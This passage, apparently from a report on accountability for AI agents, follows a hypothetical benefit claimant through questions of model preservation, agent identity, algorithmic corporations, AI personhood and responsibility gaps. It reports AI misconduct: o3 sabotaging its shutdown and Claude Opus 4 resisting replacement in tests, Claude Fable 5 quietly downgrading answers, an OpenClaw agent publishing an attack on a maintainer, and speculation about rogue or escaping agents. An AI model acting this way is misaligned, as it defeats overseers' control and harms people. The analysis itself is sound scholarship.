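Developers can also preserve old models. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly for reasons unrelated to disputes like Dana's. It describes this as a small, low-cost step. Keeping a model available to the public is expensive, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of doing so as the reason for retiring models. A court would only need the developer to load the old model for a few days and run some test cases, without giving the public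 access.

Weights alone would not reproduce the agent that handled Dana's file, because its behavior also depended on its instructions, search, tools and settings. The supplier might have stored some of these with another company. OpenAI, for example, had a feature that stored customers' reusable instructions on its servers, but it was due to close the feature on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the instructions into their own code. A supplier that moved them without saving earlier versions might no longer be able to show what its agent's instructions were in March.

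A voluntary promise to preserve weights also gives Dana no right to use them, and it may be worthless if the developer goes out of business. Escrow could solve both problems. The developer would deposit the model with an independent organisation, which would release it under agreed conditions, such as a court order or the developer's bankruptcy. But that organisation would need expensive computers to run a large model and strong security to prevent theft. A developer is unlikely to accept this for one council's contract.

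Depositing only the fingerprint would be cheaper. The developer would keep the model and, in a dispute, run the test cases itself while an expert checked that the model still matched the fingerprint. This would show that the model had not changed since the deposit, but not that it was the one that answered on 3 March. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses hardware that might fill this gap, which runs software in a sealed part of a chip and can produce a signed statement of what ran there. If the developer had used it, the log could have held a signed statement of which model handled Dana's file. But the developer would have had to install the hardware before 3 March, and would have had little reason to unless its customers insisted.

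## Continuity of the AI agent: counting copies, versions and groups

Suppose the developer had kept its old model, so the appeal body could run the same system that handled Dana's file. The appeal body might still struggle to say which AI agent stopped her benefit. The supplier could have copied the council's agent on 4 March, including its memory, and set the copy to work for a neighbouring council. Both agents would then have a record of stopping Dana's benefit, and an order to shut down "the agent responsible" could mean either or both.

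### Locke on persons

In *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694), John Locke called "person" a "forensic term", meaning that people use it to assign acts, and the credit or blame for them, to whoever did them. He distinguished a person from a human being. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, everyone else would see the same cobbler, but the person would be the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done.

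For Locke, someone is the same person as whoever did an act if they are conscious of having done it, which seems much like remembering it. He compares punishing a man for something he was never conscious of to punishing one twin for what the other did because they look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* reports disagreement about almost every aspect of his discussion, including whether he meant to explain what makes someone the same person or only how people judge it.

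Courts do punish drunks who remember nothing, and Locke defended this on the grounds that a court can prove what the drunk did, but the drunk cannot prove that he has forgotten it. Locke's argument works less well for software, because engineers can often show exactly what an agent's memory contained. If the supplier wiped the agent's memory on 5 March, it could prove this, and by Locke's test the agent would no longer be the one that wronged Dana. The test would therefore give suppliers a convenient way to clear an agent of blame.

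Locke also saw that a mind might seem to remember an act that somebody else did. He trusted God not to let this happen where reward and punishment were at stake. With an AI agent, the supplier could cause such a false memory by copying a file from one agent to another.

He limited persons to intelligent agents capable of "a law, and happiness, and misery", which probably excludes the council's agent. His answer is less useful here than his method, which was to settle what people mean by a word before asking what makes two things the same.

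### Six ways to count AI agents

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares candidates for what might have a mind, if anything in a language model does. Several of these candidates could also serve as the unit for counting AI agents, though the paper is not mainly about accountability.

The simplest way to count AI agents is to count models, each identified by its weights. But one model may be stopping benefit payments for a council, writing poems and booking flights at the same time, and it behaves very differently in each role. Counting hardware works no better, because computers in New York, Texas and California might handle successive steps of one conversation, and a single chip can handle many conversations at a time.

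Beckmann and Butlin consider the "virtual instance" a stronger candidate. This is the model's work on one conversation, wherever it runs. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even if another model takes over the conversation. The disagreement depends on what passes from one step to the next. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results and draws on them later, through links that Beckmann and Butlin call attention streams. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000, attention streams.

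Some of a model's internal states seem to contain plans. When Claude was asked to write a line rhyming with "grab it", it chose "rabbit" before it began the line. A different model taking over halfway would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models probably involves two minds. But if the same model moves to another computer, it can reread the conversation and rebuild almost exactly the same internal states.

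In Dana's case, the conversation would look continuous even if one model had searched the payroll records and another had ordered the payment system to stop her benefit. An investigator would need to know which model took each step.

A persona, the character a model adopts, can last across many conversations or disappear in the middle of one. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent whose software sometimes resumed a conversation without repeating the standing instructions that assigned its persona. Even with the conversation history intact, a single automated message could then make the agent identify itself as the underlying software. After the conversation seemed to have returned to normal, only 1 of 18 agents without the instructions still spoke as the persona, compared with all 17 agents that had kept them.

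An AI agent's memory is distinct from both its persona and its model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that two agents can share a persona while building up different memories, and that an agent can keep its history when its model changes. However, the new model may use that history differently.

The table applies six criteria to four versions of Dana's case. In the merger, the supplier combines the memories of two councils' agents that run on the same model.

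| Criterion | Agent copied | Two agents merged | Memory wiped after the wrong | Group using three developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same agent, along with everything else on that model | Same agent | Same agent | Three agents |
| Instance | The copy is a new agent | New agent | New agent if it restarts | One agent per running copy |
| Conversation | Both continue it | Unclear, since two conversations feed into one | Ends if the transcript goes too | One agent if they share a transcript |
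| Persona | Same agent | Same agent if the personas matched | Same agent | One agent if all speak as the same assistant |
| Memory | Both stopped Dana's benefit | It did everything either agent did | It did not stop Dana's benefit | Depends on what they share |
| Legal registration | Whatever the register says | Whatever the register says | Same agent | One agent if registered together |

Registration can give an answer in all four cases, but only because somebody decides what to enter. For example, the supplier might register a copy as a new agent with a clean record. The other criteria conflict, and no general theory seems likely to settle which is right. A technician looking for every system with the same fault has good reason to count systems by weights and settings, while Dana mainly needs to identify a defendant.

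### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, tell a story set in 2030. An AI assistant offers to improve someone's home internet and makes seventeen copies of itself. They consult another company's model and send out cheap open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

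Arbel and colleagues distinguish two things the law might want to know. Thin identity ties an AI agent's acts to a human principal. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals. Their argument that the law needs both goes roughly like this:

1. Sometimes a human could have prevented the harm, for instance by supervising the agent better. The law can hold that person liable only if it can trace the act to them, so it needs thin identity.
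2. Humans cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do, and an agent that needed constant watching would hardly be worth using. Some harms will happen even though every human took reasonable care.
3. AI agents pursue goals and change course when a goal becomes harder to reach. A penalty that got in the way of those goals would therefore affect their behaviour, whether or not they felt anything.
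4. The penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goals that led to the act.
5. The law therefore needs thick identity as well.

An AI agent has been compared to a Walmart employee who attacks someone. The law may hold Walmart liable if the company could have prevented the attack, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the attack most easily.

Arbel and colleagues also use twins to show why the penalty has to fall on the right target. In their example, everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is happy so long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless, and the law has to punish both. Locke asked whether punishing the twin was just, while Arbel and colleagues ask whether it works. On their view, two copies of the council's agent count as one agent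 if they share their goals, and as two if each pursues only its own success, regardless of what either remembers.

Arbel and colleagues' argument is weak where it moves from imperfect supervision to penalties for AI agents. Under strict liability, the council would have a reason to use the agent less or to bring back the check on matched records, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake about Dana. Liability for humans can therefore do more than Arbel and colleagues allow. Their argument is more convincing for an agent that works for months with little supervision on behalf of someone who is bankrupt or abroad.

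It is also hard to find out how far an agent's goals extend. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves, but the models might have been responding to the more dramatic wording.

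### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. If the supplier's founder had used one for the council's agent, it might have worked as follows:

1. The founder registers the A-corp, publicly discloses that she owns it, and puts in 50,000. The A-corp can now own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.
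2. She gives a managing AI the A-corp's private key, which lets it sign for the company.
3. The manager issues digital certificates with narrower powers to other AI agents. One agent may search payroll records but not touch payments. Another may stop payments of up to 1,000 a month.
4. An agent orders the council's payment system to stop Dana's benefit. The payment system checks its certificate against a public registry and would reject an order outside its limits.
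5. The law treats the order as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp cannot blame one of its agents for exceeding its instructions, because the law recognises no AI agent apart from the company.
6. Dana sues the A-corp, which pays her 8,300 from its assets.

The register supplies thin identity because people can use it to trace the order to the founder. Thick identity is meant to develop without anyone having to examine an AI agent's goals. The A-corp holds the resources that agents need to achieve almost anything, above all the computing power they need to run. A managing AI that gives the key to an agent with different goals may lose all these resources, so it has a strong incentive to share control only with agents whose goals match its own.

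In one example from Arbel and colleagues, a user tells one copy of Claude to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy has the key, it might let the Copenhagen copy arrange a taxi to the airport but not buy the ticket. It could grant more power later if the arrangement goes well. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that do this too often to run out of money and disappear, leaving those that pursue a consistent set of goals.

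The nearest existing laws may be those in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed partly by software. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for AI agents that act in public, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand.

The incentive argument is plausible for an agent with long-term goals, but an agent whose only task ends tonight loses little if a court takes all the company's money next year. Selection is less reassuring, because a company may fail only after it has harmed people, and it may then have no money left to compensate them. Human companies can also survive for decades while their departments work against each other. A perfectly coherent company might still have terrible goals, and if all its agents agree to cut corners, it can prosper as long as nobody catches it.

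### Empty companies, betrayal and concentrated power

Suppose the founder takes most of the A-corp's earnings for herself and leaves only 10,000 in it. Comparing tax numbers would cost 20,000 a year and prevent expected losses of 83,000, so the check would be worth paying for if the A-corp had 100,000 to lose. Because it can lose only 10,000, it does better to skip the check.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put in. They reply that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when it is a cover for fraud. They want courts to use these powers aggressively, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed that owners needed to bear more of the cost. This might get Dana paid, but it would do so by making the founder pay, and the reason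 for penalising the A-corp was that the founder could not control the agents. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of capital would be more direct.

A managing AI might also behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Suppose its A-corp has assets and prospects worth 250,000, all of which it would lose if caught stealing 1 million. If only money matters, stealing pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least 80%. The threat of losing the company's assets therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as the amount that could be stolen grows.

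Arbel and colleagues admit that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone, but think the structure would help. It would put an AI agent's resources where courts could see and seize them, and give the agent a lawful way to pursue its goals. Other A-corps that benefited from trade would have reason to stop a rogue one. An agent that copied itself and escaped would struggle to buy computing power without a company behind it. But it might not need to buy any, since the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got into another company's systems without being customers.

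Successful A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, ban them from critical sectors, or limit their size until they had earned trust. These measures would work only if voters could still impose them on companies that had become very rich. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning all companies run by algorithms, saying they would be useful mostly for crime.

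### Ships, rivers and legal persons

An A-corp is a legal person, like any company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think societies could be more flexible than this. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community grants for practical reasons and can split up. An AI system might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it was conscious. It would need an "address", such as an entry in a register, so that people could identify it and hold it to its duties.

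Law can also identify an AI agent without making it a person. The registers of keys and owners that help with traceability do this, and they are enough when the owner exists and can pay. Leibo and colleagues are more concerned with an agent that earns enough to cover its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the register may list only the dead owner.

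One proposal is to borrow from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or stop its software. The same proposal cites the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has had legal personhood since 2017, as a case where the status mainly creates duties towards the river.

Alexander and colleagues deny that suing a thing makes it a person. In 1828 an American court heard *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The procedure let the court decide who should have the casks, whoever owned them, without holding the wine responsible for anything. They seem to be right about the law, but this hardly weakens the practical proposal, since a court that can seize wine could presumably seize an ownerless agent's bank account. The victim would still have nobody to question about what happened, as when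 a ship is arrested to pay for a collision.

(The term "legal identity" can cause confusion here. Alexander and colleagues use it for a state's recognition of someone as a natural person, like a human being, which is a much stronger status than a company's.)

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider what would follow if some future AI systems had that stronger status, though they do not propose it for present systems. A government can dissolve a company but not a natural person. Alexander and Simon argue that a government could still suspend a dangerous AI system if it saved the weights and the system's current state, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension has an advantage even if AI systems have no rights, because investigators can test a suspended system later.

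### What a lasting organisation can supply

Dana's council existed on 3 March and still exists when she wins her appeal on 3 September. It owes her 3,600 whether one AI agent or eighteen stopped her benefit, and even if none of them is still running. The appeal body can therefore order the payment without deciding what makes two agents the same. Companies, similarly, have long been liable for decisions after everyone who made them has left.

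But an organisation can persist without keeping much knowledge of what it did. The head of benefits might have moved to another job, and an A-corp might have replaced every agent that worked on Dana's file. The A-corp's certificates would show which agent gave the order, but perhaps not why that agent ignored the tax numbers. Somebody would have to keep the logs and the old model so that the reason could be investigated.

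The organisation's boundaries may also be the wrong basis for deciding which agents to correct. The neighbouring council's copy needs the same correction if it uses the same search, even if it belongs to a different company. An agent at Dana's own council that already compares tax numbers does not need it.

The company can also close before the dispute is settled. The supplier's founder might wind it up and take the remaining money, or sell the agent to a new company and leave the old one with the debts. Dana would then have a claim against a company with no assets while the agent carried on working elsewhere. The law could let her claim follow the agent to its new owner, much as a court can arrest a ship regardless of who owns it. But if the buyer had retrained the agent and merged it with another, a court would have to decide whether it was still the agent the founder sold.

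## When people answer to AI systems

Suppose the council also lets claimants send messages to its AI agent. In April, after a month without rent money, Dana sends it a string of insults and it stops replying. The supplier could argue that people who get used to abusing software may go on to abuse the council's staff, so the agent should insist on basic manners. Or it could argue that the agent has interests of its own and that Dana wronged it. The first argument could be right even if the agent has no feelings, but the second could be right only if it does.

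### Help with conditions attached

*We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of the argument about manners. Friends hold each other to account for how they look after themselves, how they behave within the friendship and how they treat outsiders. Someone might tell a friend to drink less, or step in when the friend is abusive to a waiter. People may now talk to the same AI assistant for months or years. An assistant that never objects could do harm in all three areas. Users might come to harm that a friend would have warned them about, or start expecting other people to put up with anything. They might also use the assistant to hurt others, for instance by asking for a fake pornographic image of a person they know.

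Lange and colleagues conclude that an assistant's help should depend on how the user behaves. They propose three responses:

- **Distancing** means giving less. If a user is offensive or seems unhealthily attached, the assistant might adopt a cooler tone or offer only basic help.
- **Disengaging** means refusing. An assistant might decline to explain how to cheat in an exam, and ignore worse requests altogether.
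- **Discouraging** means trying to change the user's mind, as when someone asks how to carry out an acid attack. Lange and colleagues admit that this is more paternalistic.

The response should be proportionate, usually mild at first and firmer if the behaviour is serious or persistent. The agent might drop the pleasantries with Dana but still tell her how to appeal.

The worry that people who are rude to AI systems will become rude to each other is the weakest part of the case. People swear at printers without becoming rude to their colleagues, although the comparison is limited because printers don't converse. Lange and colleagues present this spillover as a risk and say that researchers still need to find out how and when to use such responses. The worry about harm to third parties is much stronger, but an assistant can refuse to make a fake image without holding anyone to account, just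 as a bank's software can block a suspicious payment.

The proposal also leaves out much of what Bovens meant by accountability. Lange and colleagues define it as judging people and imposing sanctions, and they recommend brief explanations where possible. But they do not describe a way for the user to reply, or anyone the user could appeal to. They also decline to say which norms are correct, because norms vary with culture and context. In practice, the developer or the deployer will choose them. Dana would really be answering to the council and its supplier, with the agent enforcing their rules.

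### Ending the conversation

Some deployed systems can already end conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes giving those two models this ability in the company's consumer apps. They are supposed to use it only when a user asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic tells them not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exception matters because leaving a user in danger would be a very bad way to enforce norms of self-care.

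Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) went further by adding a rule for users, in force since 12 November. The rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models, according to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026). The company says the rule is only for extreme cases with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt.

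SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests the rule could benefit the model, the user, and everyone else, including future models that learn from records of how people treated earlier ones. Anthropic built the conversation-ending feature mainly out of concern for possible AI welfare, but thought it might also help with safety.

The reason for the rule affects what counts as a good defence. A user who insults Claude while alone at home could say that no other person was affected, which is a reasonable defence if the rule protects people but irrelevant if it protects Claude. The rule also depends on whether the cruelty had a purpose, so users need a way to explain what it was. A novelist whose villain torments a robot may look cruel until they can explain that the scene is for a novel.

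### What a wrongly refused user can do

Users may not know that an AI system has made a decision against them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without notifying the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this practice in a 319-page safety document. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or had never attempted it.

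After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the switch visible. It also said its programming interface would return a reason whenever it refused a flagged request. These changes made the decisions traceable, but the company kept the restriction, partly on national security grounds. The changes also did not help anyone who had already relied on a downgraded answer.

When Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start another, edit an earlier message and try again, or send feedback. This is probably enough for most people, because they have lost very little. But retrying bypasses the decision, and nobody is obliged to reply to feedback. Goa found no published figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

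Losing an account is more serious. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the new rule does not explicitly mention bans. But it belongs to the Usage Policy, and Anthropic (2026) lists warnings, suspension and termination among its possible responses to breaches of that policy. Banned users can appeal. The figures for January to June 2026, beside those Anthropic (2026) gave for the previous six months, cover every kind of breach:

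| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The success rate roughly tripled, which could mean that the company made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more willing to admit them. The company received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in each period, and nobody outside it knows how many of the unappealed bans were wrong. These figures all predate the rule on cruelty.

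Dana would need more protection than someone using a chatbot for fun, because she cannot claim housing benefit from another council. If the agent stops replying, it should tell her why and pass her to a member of staff, and the appeal deadline should not run while she waits. Otherwise the council could wrongly stop her benefit and then use her anger as a reason not to listen.

### Due process with an off-switch

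People can owe AI systems answers for the systems' own sake only if those systems have interests. Alexander and Simon have worked out what legal procedure a future system might be owed if it qualified as a natural person. To qualify, a system might need to persist over time, be reliably inclined to act morally, and be able to reason, govern itself, keep promises and perhaps feel.

Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others oppose rights for AI partly because they fear rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon reply that pausing a system, unlike deleting it, would respect its right to continued existence and restrict only its liberty. The law already restricts human liberty for public safety, through quarantine and involuntary psychiatric care. A paused system would lose less than a human detainee, who experiences the confinement and ages during it.

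Their procedure would work roughly like this:

1. A specialised AI system, without rights of its own, watches for published signs of danger and pauses any AI person that shows them. AI persons also promise to report themselves if they detect dangerous goals.
2. A representative speaks for the paused system, which cannot speak for itself. The system can choose this representative in advance, and it may be a human or another AI.
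3. A board of humans and AI persons hears the evidence, then restarts the system or keeps it paused.
4. The representative can appeal, and the board reviews the case at regular intervals. The government may have to show each time that no new technique could make the system safe.

If the system had already done serious harm, a trial with a higher standard of proof would follow. A court might then order permanent changes to the system, or even its deletion, which Alexander and Simon would treat like a death sentence.

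One way to decide how much procedure an AI system should have is to apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case. Courts using it weigh what the person stands to lose, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk. In that case, the government had stopped a man's disability benefits. The court ruled that he was not entitled to a hearing before the benefits stopped, although a dissenting judge pointed out that his family had lost their home.

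Alexander and Simon acknowledge that pausing a system for what it might do is the most contentious step. Their definition of a person creates another difficulty. They say a system nobody could align with human values would probably never qualify as a person, so the authorities could switch it off without a hearing. The procedure would therefore protect only systems that had once seemed trustworthy, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to argue that a system had never been a person.

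Alexander and Simon also expect a fair procedure to make people safer, because a system that trusts that it will be restarted has less reason to resist a pause. This seems plausible for a system that cares about its future, but the promise to restart it has to be credible. They accept that a pause that never ends amounts to deletion, and a government might lose interest in paying for storage and reviews.

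### What one developer has promised its models

No law requires anything like this, but Anthropic has made some voluntary promises. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of released models, interview each model before retiring it, and record any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. One reason is safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it. The company also mentions users who are attached to old models, researchers who want to study them and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

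In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic produced both. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. It expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, and Anthropic suggested a blog. Staff review its essays and post them there unedited. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users but did not promise to do the same for other models.

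The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had not seen any other AI lab go this far. But these steps provide little accountability. Anthropic asks most of the questions and interviews the model only after deciding to retire it, and no independent reviewer could reverse that decision. Anthropic also acknowledges that the setting and the model's level of trust in the company can bias its answers.

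### If the system has no interests

Nobody knows whether any present system has interests. According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 gives itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious, but models' statements about themselves are unreliable. In September 2026, a project called the AI Torture Chamber upset many people. In it, a small model from Alibaba wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." According to SmarterArticles, the project had used research into how models represent pain to alter the model's internal activity. This would probably produce talk of pain whether or not the model felt any.

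Traceability and continuity make sense even if AI systems have no interests. A record of who retrained or paused the council's agent would help Dana, and courts and researchers may need the old model. If a system has interests, continuity would matter for more than settling a dispute, because the dispute might be about the system's survival.

Contestability mostly stops making sense, because there is nobody whose objection could be heard. A representative for the agent might still catch a mistaken pause, but the council or a claimant could object on their own behalf. Reparability still applies in part. Restarting a wrongly paused agent would help the people who depended on it, and correcting the fault would prevent a repeat. But compensating the agent would serve no purpose, because there is nobody to compensate.

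### The sceptics

Some critics reject the whole discussion. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that granting robots personhood dehumanises people, and in 2020 Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk called for discussing human welfare instead of robot rights. More recently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

The worry about distraction is partly justified. Claude Opus 3 got an interview, a written record and a blog, while a user whose conversation Claude ends gets a feedback button. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the user usually loses much less than a model with interests would, and Anthropic describes preserving weights as cheap. But Dana lost her home, and she certainly has interests. A council that spent time on its agent's welfare before fixing her appeal would have its priorities wrong.

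A company could also use an AI system's supposed status to protect itself. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, without claiming that the chatbot could suffer. Giving AI systems rights might provide companies with new excuses. Alexander and Simon mention that AI persons might one day have a right to privacy, which courts would have to balance against the need to inspect them. If the council's agent had such a right, the supplier could cite it to withhold the log from Dana's appeal body. The law could prevent this by letting only an independent representative invoke the right, and by never letting the right block evidence that a wronged person needs.

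## Whether accountability can be impossible whatever the procedure

Most of the failures Dana might face can be fixed, at least in principle. A council that deletes its log too soon could keep it longer, and a law could give power to a reviewer who has none. But some researchers think AI creates cases that such changes can't fix, because nobody is in a position to answer for what happened.

### From four barriers to a responsibility gap

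In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relied on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisited them for machine learning.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is responsible for a harm. Machine learning makes this worse because developers build on existing models that many other people helped make. A second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault. If software for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, its makers can describe any missed tumour as an expected error, even though people chose to release the software at that accuracy. A third is that people blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A fourth is that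 companies claim ownership of software but use licences to disclaim liability for what it does.

Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers largely to how companies make and sell software, and to the mystique around computers, rather than to anything inherent in software. Their best evidence that the barriers can weaken is the research on algorithmic discrimination. Many computer scientists came to treat unfair results as something developers had to correct, when they could have dismissed them as a bug or a fact of statistics. Cooper and colleagues suggest addressing the problem of many hands with audits at each stage of development and with strict liability.

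Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. On his account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by supplying an operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

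Matthias argues that when a machine learns while in use, there may be no one who can be held responsible for what it does. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Neither had enough control to be held responsible, so Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

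Dana's case differs from Matthias's example because the supplier designed the agent's search to ignore tax numbers, and the head of benefits waived the check that might have caught the mistake. The case would be closer if the agent had learned on the job that skipping tax numbers got through the files faster. Even then, somebody at the council would have decided to let it learn on real claims. Matthias allows for something similar in a footnote about a lift that learns, whose manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

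Victims can also be compensated when there is a gap in responsibility. Matthias observes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. He later put more emphasis on power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Replies to Matthias

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it remains with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. This does not answer Matthias, who never assigned any responsibility to the machine. He argued that the people lacked control, and showing that the machine is not responsible does not give them control.

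Kiener (2025) argues that numerous people are usually responsible for harm caused by AI. This describes Dana's case better, because the supplier and the head of benefits both contributed to the mistake, and her difficulty is getting either of them to answer. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces the responsibility gap to questions about how groups act and the problem of many hands, which is one of Nissenbaum's barriers.

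According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, responsibility gaps exist, but people should sometimes welcome them. That may be right when every option is terrible and somebody has to choose, but stopping the wrong person's benefit was not such a dilemma.

Philosophers have also distinguished four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Procedure may help with some of these more than others. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes working out the causes of a harm from records of what AI agents did. It aims to address the gaps in culpability and public accountability, because both depend on evidence.

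Matthias's argument is strongest as an argument about blame. Accountability in Bovens's sense can begin before anyone knows who is to blame, and can continue even if nobody is. Cooper and colleagues likewise accept that an organisation that did not directly cause a harm may still have to answer for it, because of its position or because it can explain what happened. The council would owe Dana an explanation even if its agent had made a mistake no one could have predicted.

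### Twenty conditions and an agent called OpenClaw

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim than Matthias. They argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability.

The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle's account of institutions. Someone can be a company director only under rules that create that status and determine who can hold it, no matter how much they know about business. Nguyen and colleagues think the same is true of being accountable. If no party has the capacities that the role requires, nobody can be held to account, however hard people try.

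They searched a database of academic papers, screened the 472 results, followed up citations, and ended up with 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from a wider project on accountability. They drew up 20 conditions from this material and turned each into a question, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. Two conditions came only from the interviews. One was that people building AI systems often had no contact with the standards meant to govern them. The other was a flat assumption that AI systems cannot be punished.

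The questions were tested on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, and presented itself as "a scientific coding specialist". The lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." in OpenClaw's default instructions encourage agents to present themselves this way.

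For over a week nobody could identify the person running the agent, so the agent was the only identifiable actor. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent. Most of these appeared in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than to the maintainer's account or the original exchange. The agent later apologised, then kept submitting changes to other projects.

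Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. The three they did not find were commercial pressure, people deferring to the AI system's judgment, and claims that the system was too complex to govern. They describe these as undetected rather than absent because they used three public sources. They also acknowledge that choosing an unusually autonomous system may have raised the count.

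The number of conditions a system meets is a poor measure of how unaccountable it is. Three of the conditions are that the system lacks legal personhood, lacks the characteristics of a natural person, and cannot understand or learn from consequences. The council's agent presumably meets all three, so it would meet at least three conditions even if the council answered every question Dana asked and paid her in full.

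### What "regardless of effort" leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues qualify their claim in an important way. No effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement stays as it is, but the arrangement itself can often change. An appendix classifies the conditions by what it would take to remove them:

| What would remove the condition | Number of conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing measures | 3 | The person named as responsible has no authority to intervene |
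| Existing measures in some cases, new arrangements in others | 3 | People mistake an AI agent for a human being |
| New arrangements, such as different laws or incentives | 10 | Nobody can trace a harm to a particular decision, data source or person |
| New arrangements in some cases, nothing in others | 1 | The law is unclear, fragmented or missing |
| Nothing | 3 | An AI system cannot feel remorse |

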